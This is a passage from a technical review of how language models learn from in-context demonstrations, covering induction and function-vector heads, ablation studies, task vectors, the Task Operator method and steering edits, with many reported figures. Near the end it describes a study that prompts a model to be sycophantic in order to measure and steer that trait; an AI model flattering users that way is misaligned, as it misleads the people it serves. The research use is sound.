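|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair of letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated final letter | 91.5% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The effects in InternLM2-20B were mostly smaller. On the first task, removing 3% of heads lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 72.5%.

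Crosbie and Shutova measured how much better models did on ordinary language tasks with ten demonstrations than with a zero-shot prompt. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On film reviews, removing the top induction heads made the model do worse with demonstrations than with a zero-shot prompt.

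They also left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the first letter task, blocking this pattern in 1% of the heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. These heads therefore seem to contribute mainly through this attention pattern.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Crosbie and Shutova didn't check whether the heads they removed were also function-vector heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head an induction score and the score Todd and colleagues had used to choose heads for function vectors.

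The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed 1% to 20% of the heads in each model and tested it on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

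To control for the overlap, they repeated the test but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

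The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their results conflict with earlier work.

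The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Their score measures how much a head helps the model answer prompts with demonstrations, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Removing heads chosen for their effect on accuracy should therefore lower accuracy more. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, which avoids reusing the same data, but the advantage remains.

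Some of the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova may also come from the tasks, where the answer, "Foo" or "Bar", always appears in the prompt, so the model can copy it. Their attention-blocking test stops a head at the end of the prompt from attending to the earlier labels. This doesn't separate the two kinds of head either, because function-vector heads also get much of their information from the demonstrations' outputs.

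*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the controlled test on three models of about 3 billion weights, all trained on the same text. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy with demonstrations, and induction heads mattered more for improvement over the course of a text. However, removing larger shares of induction heads reduced accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so the importance of copying depends partly on how a model is built.

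### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

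They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, which makes their attention less like pure copying. But some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, which is hard to explain if induction is a stepping stone. Removing heads with high function-vector scores but low induction scores also still hurt accuracy, which is hard to explain if the combination is essential.

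To test the role of copying, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text but ignored its errors on every token that completed a repeated pair of tokens. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so having less training data didn't cause the drop.

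On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the demonstrations. When the researchers chose demonstrations without it, the altered model did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered to its performance.

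Models of this size, at least, therefore don't need a sudden rise of strong induction heads to learn tasks from demonstrations. Weaker induction could still help function-vector heads develop, because the altered model kept some of it. In a stricter version that also ignored near-repetitions, average accuracy on prompts whose demonstrations left out the right answer fell to 12.8%, but that version ignored more than half of the training tokens. The results also provide little evidence about antonyms, since both main models scored below 3% on them.

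### Copying a word or signalling a task

If a head copies from whichever demonstration matches the query, no fixed vector can replace its output. For example, a head might attend entirely to "cold" when the query is "hot", and entirely to "short" when the query is "tall". With the invented value vectors used earlier, its output is (4, 0) for "hot" and (0, 8) for "tall". The best single vector is their average, (2, 4). The head's output minus this average is (2, −4) for "hot" and (−2, 4) for "tall".

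A head that signals the task can write nearly the same vector for every query. Averaging its output over many antonym prompts keeps the signal, which Todd and colleagues relied on when they built function vectors. In an ablation, replacing a function-vector head's output with its average over many tasks removes the signal, whereas using its average over antonym prompts would preserve most of it. Averaging over antonym prompts would still disrupt a head that copies particular words.

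*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for this difference. It reports that some induction heads copy single tokens, while others, which it calls concept induction heads, copy the meaning of whole words. In tests on Llama 2 7B, the prompt listed ten words and then began a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. With the token-copying heads removed, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still give translations, synonyms and antonyms. Removing the concept induction heads instead made it worse at those three tasks, though it could still copy nonsense.

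They then moved the outputs of chosen heads between translation prompts:

| Heads | Taken from | Put into | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction heads | Spanish to Italian, for "child" | Japanese to Chinese, for another word | The Chinese word for "child" |
| Function-vector heads | French to English | German to Russian | The original word's meaning, but in English |

The concept heads determined which word the model translated, and the function-vector heads determined the output language. Replaying a task on new words requires the language signal, but the concept heads' output would carry over the old word. The two groups weren't fully separate, because in both Llama models the head that scored highest for copying concepts was also the top function-vector head.

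For classification, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish promoting the whole set of labels from choosing the right one. In a sentiment task, a fixed vector could promote both "positive" and "negative", since this is useful for every query, but choosing between them depends on the query. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded roughly to the top 20% of heads for promoting the label set, but only to the top 50% for choosing the right label.

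This suggests that part of what induction heads contribute to classification doesn't depend on the query. That part can't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, though, because they took the most probable candidate label as the model's answer. Heads that only raised the probabilities of all the labels equally would not have affected accuracy.

### Instructions and demonstrations

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "give the opposite of each word". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested whether models use the same heads for instructions as for demonstrations. They scored each head by how much its average output under an instruction restored the right answer when unhelpful text replaced the instruction. The instruction function vectors they built from the top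 20 heads raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

Demonstrations and instructions shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even 4 is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Both overlaps were the same before and after instruction tuning.

Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads for one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, with activations from the other. The instruction heads usually worked better with activations from demonstrations than the demonstration heads did with activations from instructions. The instruction heads therefore seem to carry some information about demonstrated tasks too, more than the demonstration heads carry about instructed tasks.

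Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger edit. Either way, a demonstration function vector is not the model's only representation of a task. These scores measure what can restore an answer, and the team didn't remove the heads to see which ones each kind of prompt depends on.

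### Backup heads

If removing a head lowers accuracy, the intact model depended on it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found "backup heads", which take over when the usual ones are missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour between whole attention layers in the 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model. That model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and was one proposed cause of the behaviour.

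*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of the network compensates for a removed head by comparing the head's direct contribution to the right word's score with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

One explanation is that a backup head adds the missing 0.3. Another is that a later head had been subtracting 0.3 in response to the original head and stops when that head is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) supports the second explanation for a task about choosing the right person's name, where the heads that seemed to compensate were already counteracting other heads in the intact model. Normalisation can also hide a head's importance, because it scales up the remaining activations when one contribution disappears.

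Compensation is a particular problem when researchers remove only one head. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small models had a head with a high induction score, but removing the highest-scoring head had only a weak effect on copying in the GPT-2 models. Other induction heads may have done the copying instead.

Yin and Steinhardt reduce this problem by removing up to a fifth of the heads at once, but their control for overlap reintroduces it. The control leaves the top function-vector heads in place, and these also have fairly high induction scores, so they might do some copying when the stronger induction heads are gone. The small drop in accuracy therefore shows that large models can perform nearly as well without most induction heads, but those heads may still contribute when they are present. Removing both groups together would help settle this. If accuracy fell by much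 more than the sum of the two separate drops, each group probably compensates when only the other is removed.

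## Replaying demonstrations without showing them: where a fixed vector is enough and where it fails

To replay demonstrations, researchers record how the demonstrations change a model's activations, then apply that change as an edit while the model runs on the query alone. They then measure how much of the demonstrations' benefit returns. A single fixed vector restores most of it for antonyms and many other one-word tasks, but very little for reversing a list of letters. A fixed vector may fail on some tasks because it is too simple to express them, or because the network needs the information in more than one place.

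### A single demonstration blended from many

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration made by mixing the ones in the prompt. In the antonym prompt, the vector at the last arrow might hold the average of the inputs, "hot" and "tall", and the average of the outputs, "cold" and "short". If injected into "fast →", it would work like one demonstration that maps the average input to the average output.

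The idea comes from small transformers with linear attention, trained on regression problems. Each demonstration had three tokens: an input, an empty token standing for the arrow, and an output. Dong and colleagues proved that training can settle on weights that make the first layer join each input to its output and fill the arrow tokens with weighted sums of the demonstrations. With these weights, later layers run GD++, the modified gradient descent of von Oswald and colleagues, and use the sums as extra demonstrations. Networks they trained developed weights close to this pattern.

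The extra demonstrations didn't make the networks more accurate. In theory, they help only when training randomly blanks out tokens, because they then serve as backups. This may be why Yang, Lin and colleagues often found weak task vectors in networks they trained from scratch.

### The rank limit

If a task vector is only one demonstration, there are tasks it can't express. Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, with (1, 0) standing for "a" and (0, 1) for "A". The correct map swaps the two:

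$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, which is two here. A learner that takes one gradient step from zero weights adds up the products $y\,x^{\top}$ of the demonstrations, apart from a constant. From "a → A" and "A → a", it gets the right matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}(1 \;\; 0) + \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}(0 \;\; 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

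If the network averages the demonstrations before it multiplies, the input and the output both become (½, ½), and the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2\\ 1/2\end{pmatrix}(1/2 \;\; 1/2) = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4\\ 1/4 & 1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, and it maps "a" to (¼, ¼), exactly between "a" and "A", because averaging removes the information about which output belongs to which input.

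No other way of mixing the demonstrations would solve the problem, because a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose a rank-one matrix $W$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Both vectors are outputs of $W$, and all its outputs lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B by combining tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The prompts had ten demonstrations:

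| Task | Demonstrations, one direction | Vector, one direction | Demonstrations, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Present to past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |

On the letter task, the vector could still produce the right letter, but not reliably in the right case, like the halfway answer in the example. It did better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, against 83% with demonstrations). Dong and colleagues point out that both exceptions are consistent with the proof if a word and its opposite have opposite vectors.

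The rank argument probably doesn't explain the failures, even though they match the prediction. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, yet the task vector did this with 91% accuracy. The network evidently combines the vector with information about letters that it learned in training, so the limit on a linear learner need not apply.

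A simpler explanation also accounts for the exceptions, without any assumption about opposite vectors. A mixed task contains two relations, and the model has to use the query to choose between them. A vector that encodes only one relation can't make it do this. Antonyms and copying require no such choice because the relation is the same in both directions. The past-tense result is also hard to interpret because the model did poorly on the mixed version even with demonstrations.

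### Using several vectors

If each vector acts like a demonstration, several should work better than one. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama 13B, using prompts that still contained a few demonstrations. They replaced the activations at all arrows with task vectors, each from a different prompt. On the mixed tasks with two demonstrations, accuracy was 56.5% without edits, 62.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 64.5% with vectors at all arrows. On the other kinds of task, the extra vectors raised or lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

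Adding a second ordinary demonstration raised accuracy on the mixed tasks by almost 12 points. Adding a vector to a prompt that already has demonstrations raises accuracy much less, so the vector doesn't seem to act as a full demonstration.

A vector with no demonstrations usually did better than one ordinary demonstration with no vector. The vector scored 85.2% on grammar tasks, compared with 56.2% for the demonstration, and 73.5% on translation, compared with 57.8%. On factual knowledge the two were nearly equal. The vector might do better because it is distilled from ten demonstrations and so acts as a better example than a random one. The conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states its conjecture in this looser form, describing the vector as a representative demonstration. A vector that encodes the task without resembling a demonstration could also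 produce the same scores.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, also favour several specific vectors over a single one. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, suggest why one might not be enough. They gave Llama 3.2 3B five demonstrations of one task and replaced some of its activations with average activations from another task. Replacing them at only the last demonstration token, or only the first query token, never made the model switch tasks at any of its 28 layers. When they replaced the layer 8 activations at the outputs of all five demonstrations, the model capitalised words it had been prompted to repeat in 94% of cases.

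That was one of the best results. Only 7 of the 56 pairs of tasks reached 50%, and the average was 16.7%. Transfer failed even between two versions of the capitalising task when only one ended its answers with a full stop, so the activations carried the form of the answer as well as the operation.

The title overstates the conflict with earlier work, because Cheng and Zhang didn't overwrite the last token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues take their task vectors. Both findings can be true if the task information is stored at the demonstrations' outputs in early layers and attention later gathers it at the final token.

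### Precise answers and changes of tone

The best kind of vector also depends on the task. Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors. The last two rows show the share of outputs with the desired tone:

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Make a toxic sentence harmless | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
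| Turn a complaint positive | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

Function vectors even made the tone worse. They worked best on tasks such as naming capital cities, where the 20 most important heads had a large combined effect. That effect was small for detoxification. Brumley and colleagues infer that a few heads can carry a precise function, but that changing the tone depends on more of the network.

Part of the difference came from where they added the vector. Adding function vectors at a middle layer instead of a third of the way through the network improved the average result on tone by about 10%, and adding them at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. On the precise tasks, every change of location made both methods worse.

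The comparison on tone gave in-context vectors an advantage. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and the number of demonstrations for each task, but did not tune the function vectors. They also excluded very repetitive outputs from the scoring, and in-context vectors produced more repetitive text. The function-vector result for detoxification had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

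### An affine edit at every head

In the exact identity $u = w\,u' + b$, demonstrations scale an attention head's output as well as adding to it. Xiong and colleagues turned the identity into a method of replay named Task Operator:

1. Run the model on eight demonstrations and a query, and record $w$ and $b$ for every head at each token of the query and of the generated answer.
2. Repeat this with 32 different queries, whose correct answers aren't needed, and average the results.
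3. Keep separate averages for fixed prompt tokens such as "Input:" and "Output:". Use one shared average for all tokens of the query's content and another for all generated tokens.
4. Run the model on a new query alone, and replace each head's output $u$ with $w\,u + b$.

The stored numbers stay the same, but the edit still varies with the query because it multiplies the head's current output. The edit is approximate because of the averaging.

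Xiong and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks. These were the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Demonstrations | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 68.75% | 0% | 49.22% | 36.72% | 67.19% |
| Singular to plural | 82.81% | 0% | 64.84% | 53.91% | 75.00% |
| Capitalise letters | 100% | 0% | 94.53% | 98.44% | 100% |
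| Reverse a list | 67.19% | 0% | 9.38% | 21.09% | 60.16% |
| Delete repeated letters | 76.56% | 0% | 9.38% | 57.03% | 65.62% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.75% | 58.76% | 73.69% | 63.61% | 78.62% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 61.20% | 19.00% | 26.00% | 22.40% | 50.60% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.85% | 21.21% | 22.73% | 19.70% | 33.33% |

The zero-shot scores of 0% are expected, because a prompt such as "Input: wait, Output:" doesn't indicate the task. The operator recovered most of the benefit of the demonstrations on all the non-mathematical tasks, including list reversal, where the task vector recovered very little.

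The function vector's 57.03% on deleting repeated letters is an important exception. The correct output depends on the whole input list, yet adding the same vector for every list restored three-quarters of the benefit of demonstrations. The function vector averaged 55.8% over ten random sets of demonstrations, so the result wasn't due to a lucky choice. The operator averaged 63.9%. But in both Llama models, the function vector scored only 2.34% on this task, while demonstrations gave 33.59% and 37.50%.

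A fixed vector can therefore trigger an operation that depends on the input, provided the network already has a procedure for it. The operator must work similarly on list reversal, because it applies the same $w$ and $b$ to every letter and so can't specify that the last letter comes first. When Xiong and colleagues stored separate values for each position instead, accuracy on reversal fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The model's own attention heads must therefore work out the order once the operator has put them in the right state.

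### Reasoning or the form of the answer

On the mathematics and science questions, some of the benefit may come from putting the answer in the expected format. The scoring program looked for the words "The answer is", which appeared in every demonstration but not in the zero-shot prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 21% on GPQA zero-shot, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that some answers were marked wrong because of their format.

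A transfer test suggests the same. In Qwen3-4B, an operator extracted from GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 23.6% to 51.2%, as much as one extracted from MATH-500. On GPQA, the GSM8K operator raised accuracy only from 17.7% to 21.7%, while one extracted from GPQA raised it to 33.3%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the operator captures a reusable part of step-by-step reasoning. But GSM8K and MATH-500 answers have the same form, while GPQA answers are letters, so answer format could explain much of the difference in transfer.

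*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) separates these effects for questions about images. It trains a context vector, which affects the choice among possible answers, and a readout vector, which makes the model give an answer at all. On two datasets, the context vector alone raised the share of prompts for which the right answer was the most probable of the possible answers by 10 and 14 percentage points. But the model generated the right answer for only 0.3% and 10.5% of prompts, because the most probable next token usually wasn't an answer. A vector can therefore carry the right information and still get a low replay score.

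### Where the operator's advantage comes from

Task vectors and function vectors act at a fixed token of the prompt, whereas Task Operator also edits the query's content and every generated token. It differs from them in two ways, then: it scales activations, and it acts in more places. Xiong and colleagues tested each difference in Qwen3-4B by removing parts of the operator:

| Edit | English to French | Reverse a list | Delete repeated letters | GSM8K |
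|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |
| Full operator | 67.2% | 39.1% | 17.2% | 86.2% |
| Without edits to the answer | 66.4% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 77.3% |
| Without edits to the query's content | 67.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 85.4% |
| Fixed prompt tokens only | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 79.6% |
| Fixed prompt tokens, scaling only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79.8% |
| Fixed prompt tokens, adding only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

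Editing only the fixed tokens was enough for translation, but most of the advantage on reversal came from also editing the letters and the answer. When limited to the fixed tokens, the operator scored 9.4% on deleting repeated letters, below the 16.4% of an ordinary function vector in the same model. Much of the poor performance of fixed vectors on such tasks is therefore due to where researchers put them.

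For the last row, Xiong and colleagues set every $w$ to 1 and recalculated the vectors as average differences, and accuracy was zero on all five word and letter tasks. This is weak evidence that addition can't replay a task without scaling, because a single function vector reached 94.5% in this model on one of those tasks, capitalising letters.

The failure more likely comes from adding an approximate vector at every head, because the errors can build up from layer to layer. Brumley and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added function vectors at several layers, which reduced accuracy on precise tasks and made the text less fluent. The ablation shows only that an edit at every head needs scaling, and the task itself may not need it.

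### More demonstrations, fewer edits and new wording

Adding demonstrations to the prompt at first improved the operator on reversal and on deleting repeated letters, then made it worse. Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to $w$ approaching zero as the demonstrations take up more of the attention, which makes the replay noisier.

They avoided this by splitting the demonstrations into groups of eight, extracting an operator from each group and averaging the operators. In Llama 3.1 8B, using 64 demonstrations this way instead of 8 raised accuracy from 28.1% to 46.1% on deleting repeated letters and from 51.6% to 54.7% on reversal. They also tried dividing the attention on 64 demonstrations by eight, to keep $w$ close to its value with eight demonstrations. Accuracy was then 51.6% on deleting repeated letters, but only 43.0% on reversal.

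The operator often works better with some of its edits removed. To rank the edits, Xiong and colleagues switched off the edit at one layer and token at a time and measured how much less probable the original answers became. Keeping only the top 1% of edits almost always failed, while keeping 20% preserved nearly all the accuracy on reversal. On deleting repeated letters, keeping 20% raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 65.6% to 82.8%, above the 76.6% it reached with demonstrations. However, 20% was the best of several percentages tried on the test questions. When they used separate data to choose how many edits to keep, they kept 40% and got 75.0%.

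Changing the prompt's wording also affected the operator. When operators were extracted and tested in the arrow format, Qwen3-8B scored 62.5% on translation but only 7.8% on deleting repeated letters. Demonstrations also worked less well on the deletion task in this format, but still reached 35.2%.

How much computation the operator saves depends on whether the model already keeps the demonstrations' keys and values in memory. If it doesn't, the operator required about a ninth of the computation of a prompt with eight demonstrations on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, and after about 36 questions it had saved as much computation as extracting it took. If the keys and values are already in memory, the operator saves only about 5% per question, and it would take almost 6,000 questions to make up for the extraction. It still reduces the memory used from 216 to 25 megabytes.

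### When demonstrations don't help

Neither demonstrations nor the operator helped the Llama models much on the harder questions. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.6% zero-shot, 28.8% with demonstrations and 25.4% with the operator. On GPQA, Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.3%, 24.2% and 22.7% in the same three conditions. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator reproduces the effect of demonstrations rather than improving performance in general.

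This is weak evidence, because an edit with no effect would give similar results. GPQA also has only 198 questions, so differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

On list reversal, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.3% with an operator extracted from eight queries and 48.4% with demonstrations. With an operator extracted from 32 queries, the score fell to 51.6%, closer to the result the operator was supposed to reproduce. If the operator simply improved the model, a better estimate would not be expected to lower the score. But the match is imperfect in Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 31.3% on reversal with the operator and only 21.9% with demonstrations, so it must have answered some queries correctly with the operator that it got wrong with demonstrations.

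### Thought patches replay instructions

Mazzawi and colleagues replayed prompts in Gemma 3 1B by making fixed changes to its weights, which they call thought patches. The prompts were instructions such as "Multiply the numbers:", without demonstrations. The results may not carry over to demonstrations, because Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations work through partly different attention heads.

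For each sample token $i$, the instruction changes the attention output by some vector $\delta_i$. A reusable patch needs one vector $\delta$ for all tokens, and the natural choice is the one with the smallest total squared error, $\sum_i \lVert\delta - \delta_i\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta - \delta_i) = 0, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i .$$

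The best vector in this sense is the average difference between activations with and without the instruction, which gives a reason for the existing practice of building steering vectors this way. But the vector closest to the exact ones may not give the best answers, because later layers may be much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

The patch also changes the first matrix $W$ of the feed-forward network, which allows the correction to vary with the input. If $a_i$ is the attention output without the instruction, the added matrix $M$ should send each $a_i$ to $W\delta_i$. The least-squares solution is

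$$M = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the invented example from the section on algebra, "fast" had $a = (2, 2)$ and required a correction of (1, 0), and "tiny" had $a = (-2, 4)$ and required (5, −1). One matrix gives both corrections exactly:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 & 1\\ 1/6 & -1/6\end{pmatrix}.$$

No matrix can also be right for "early", which has the same $a$ as "fast" but requires a different correction.

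Mazzawi and colleagues calculated the patches for translation and arithmetic from ten examples, and those for capitals from five:

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The translation figures measure similarity of meaning, so they aren't directly comparable with the accuracy on capitals. The arithmetic figures are the highest reached during ten rounds of fitting, measured on 20 test problems. The result on capitals may be poor partly because there were fewer examples, and partly because the patch has to make the model retrieve a different stored fact for every country.

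The team also made patches from contexts containing small dictionaries of new facts. With 32 entries, the patched model found the right value 91% of the time when questions were worded like those used to make the patch, but only 42.7% when they were reworded. With four entries, rewording lowered accuracy from 100% to 83.3%.

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and the formula shows how this can happen. The formula's inverse exists only if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole activation space. A few short examples can't span a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, so many different matrices fit them equally well. These matrices can give very different results for a question whose activations point in a new direction.

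### What successful replay can prove

Like the exact weight updates, these edits come from activations that in-context learning has already produced, so they compress its result without explaining how the network reached it. If the edits work on new queries, much of this result doesn't depend on the particular query. Experiments that restrict the edits to certain tokens show which locations are enough for them to work.

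Accuracy is a crude measure even of how well an edit reproduces the result. If a prompted model gives the right label a probability of 99% and the edited model gives it 51%, both are correct. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the probabilities themselves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

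$$D = \sum_c P_{\text{demo}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{demo}}(c)}{P_{\text{edit}}(c)} ,$$

where $c$ runs over the possible labels. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and with two labels the example gives about 0.62. In tests of four existing methods, a smaller divergence generally went with higher accuracy.

They then designed an edit to reduce the divergence. It uses ridge regression to predict how demonstrations would change the zero-shot activation $h$, then adds the predicted change $Wh$ to get $h' = h + Wh$. On eight classification datasets, this raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods.

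But a close match in probabilities is weak evidence about the mechanism. This edit changes the transformer's final output, after all the attention and feed-forward layers, so it can match the effect of demonstrations without recreating any of the steps that led to it. Kwon and colleagues also improved small models by 6.4% with vectors from a larger one, and those vectors can't be records of what the small models do with demonstrations.

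Edits that outperform demonstrations raise the same problem. Yang, Cho and colleagues directly trained vectors that did better than a prompt with eight demonstrations, and the best pruned version of Task Operator also did so on the task of deleting repeated letters. These edits are useful for getting a model to do a task, but when they produce correct answers that the demonstrations don't, they depart from in-context learning.

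Replay is better evidence about a mechanism when it tests a prediction that other explanations don't make. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this in a small transformer that predicts the next state in a sequence. Each sequence has its own table of transition probabilities between states. The experiment injects a task vector from sequence A into sequence B. If the later layers get the table only from this vector, the network should apply A's table to B's current state. For example, if state 1 usually leads to state 2 in A and to state 3 in B, the network should predict state 2 after state 1 in B.

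The patched network's predictions resembled those of a statistical model that infers the table from A and takes the current state from B. Repeating A's original prediction would have given a different answer whenever the two sequences were in different states, and so would inferring the table from B. This supports the view that the vector supplies the table and the later layers apply it to the current state.

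## Measuring the change a prompt makes to activations

Researchers can record a model's activations with and without a prompt and look for the kind of edit that turns one set into the other, whereas replay starts with an edit and tests how well it works. Most of these recording studies use instructions, such as "What emotion does this text express?", rather than demonstrations. Their results may not apply to demonstrations, because Davidson and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt work through mechanisms that only partly overlap.

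### The difference at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what an instruction does at every token of a model's response. They first generated a response with an instruction in the prompt, for example one that makes the model sycophantic. They then ran the model on that same response twice, with and without the instruction before it. At response token $i$ in a given layer, the effect of the instruction is

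$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}} .$$

An instruction normally also affects the later words of a response by changing the earlier ones. Here both runs contain the same response, so $\Delta_i$ excludes that effect. It includes only what attention carries from the instruction to token $i$, either directly or through the tokens in between.

A steering vector added equally at every token would reproduce these differences if they all had the same direction $z$ and the same length. Heyman and Vandeputte kept the assumption of a shared direction but found that the lengths varied. In layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. The effect was consistently stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could become either more or less sycophantic. Other models and traits also showed large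 variation between tokens.

The pattern suggested that a token's own activation might predict how strongly the instruction affects it. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replaced the constant vector with

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^{\top}h_i + b)\; z ,$$

where training sets $w$, $b$ and $z$ for each trait, and the experimenter chooses the overall strength $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and $w^{\top}h_i + b$ is 3 at one token and −1 at another. The edit then adds $3z$ to the first token and nothing to the second. Wherever the expression is positive, this is an affine edit.

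Such a dependence is likely because a token's own activation determines its attention query, and so how strongly it attends to the instruction. In the exact identity for one attention head, the vector to add also depends on what the head would have produced without the demonstrations.

### How well the token-dependent edit works

Researchers can train the edit to match the prompted activations, or to make the prompted response more likely without requiring the activations to match. For most of their tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the edit only on coherent responses that followed the instruction, so it could become more reliable than the instruction itself.

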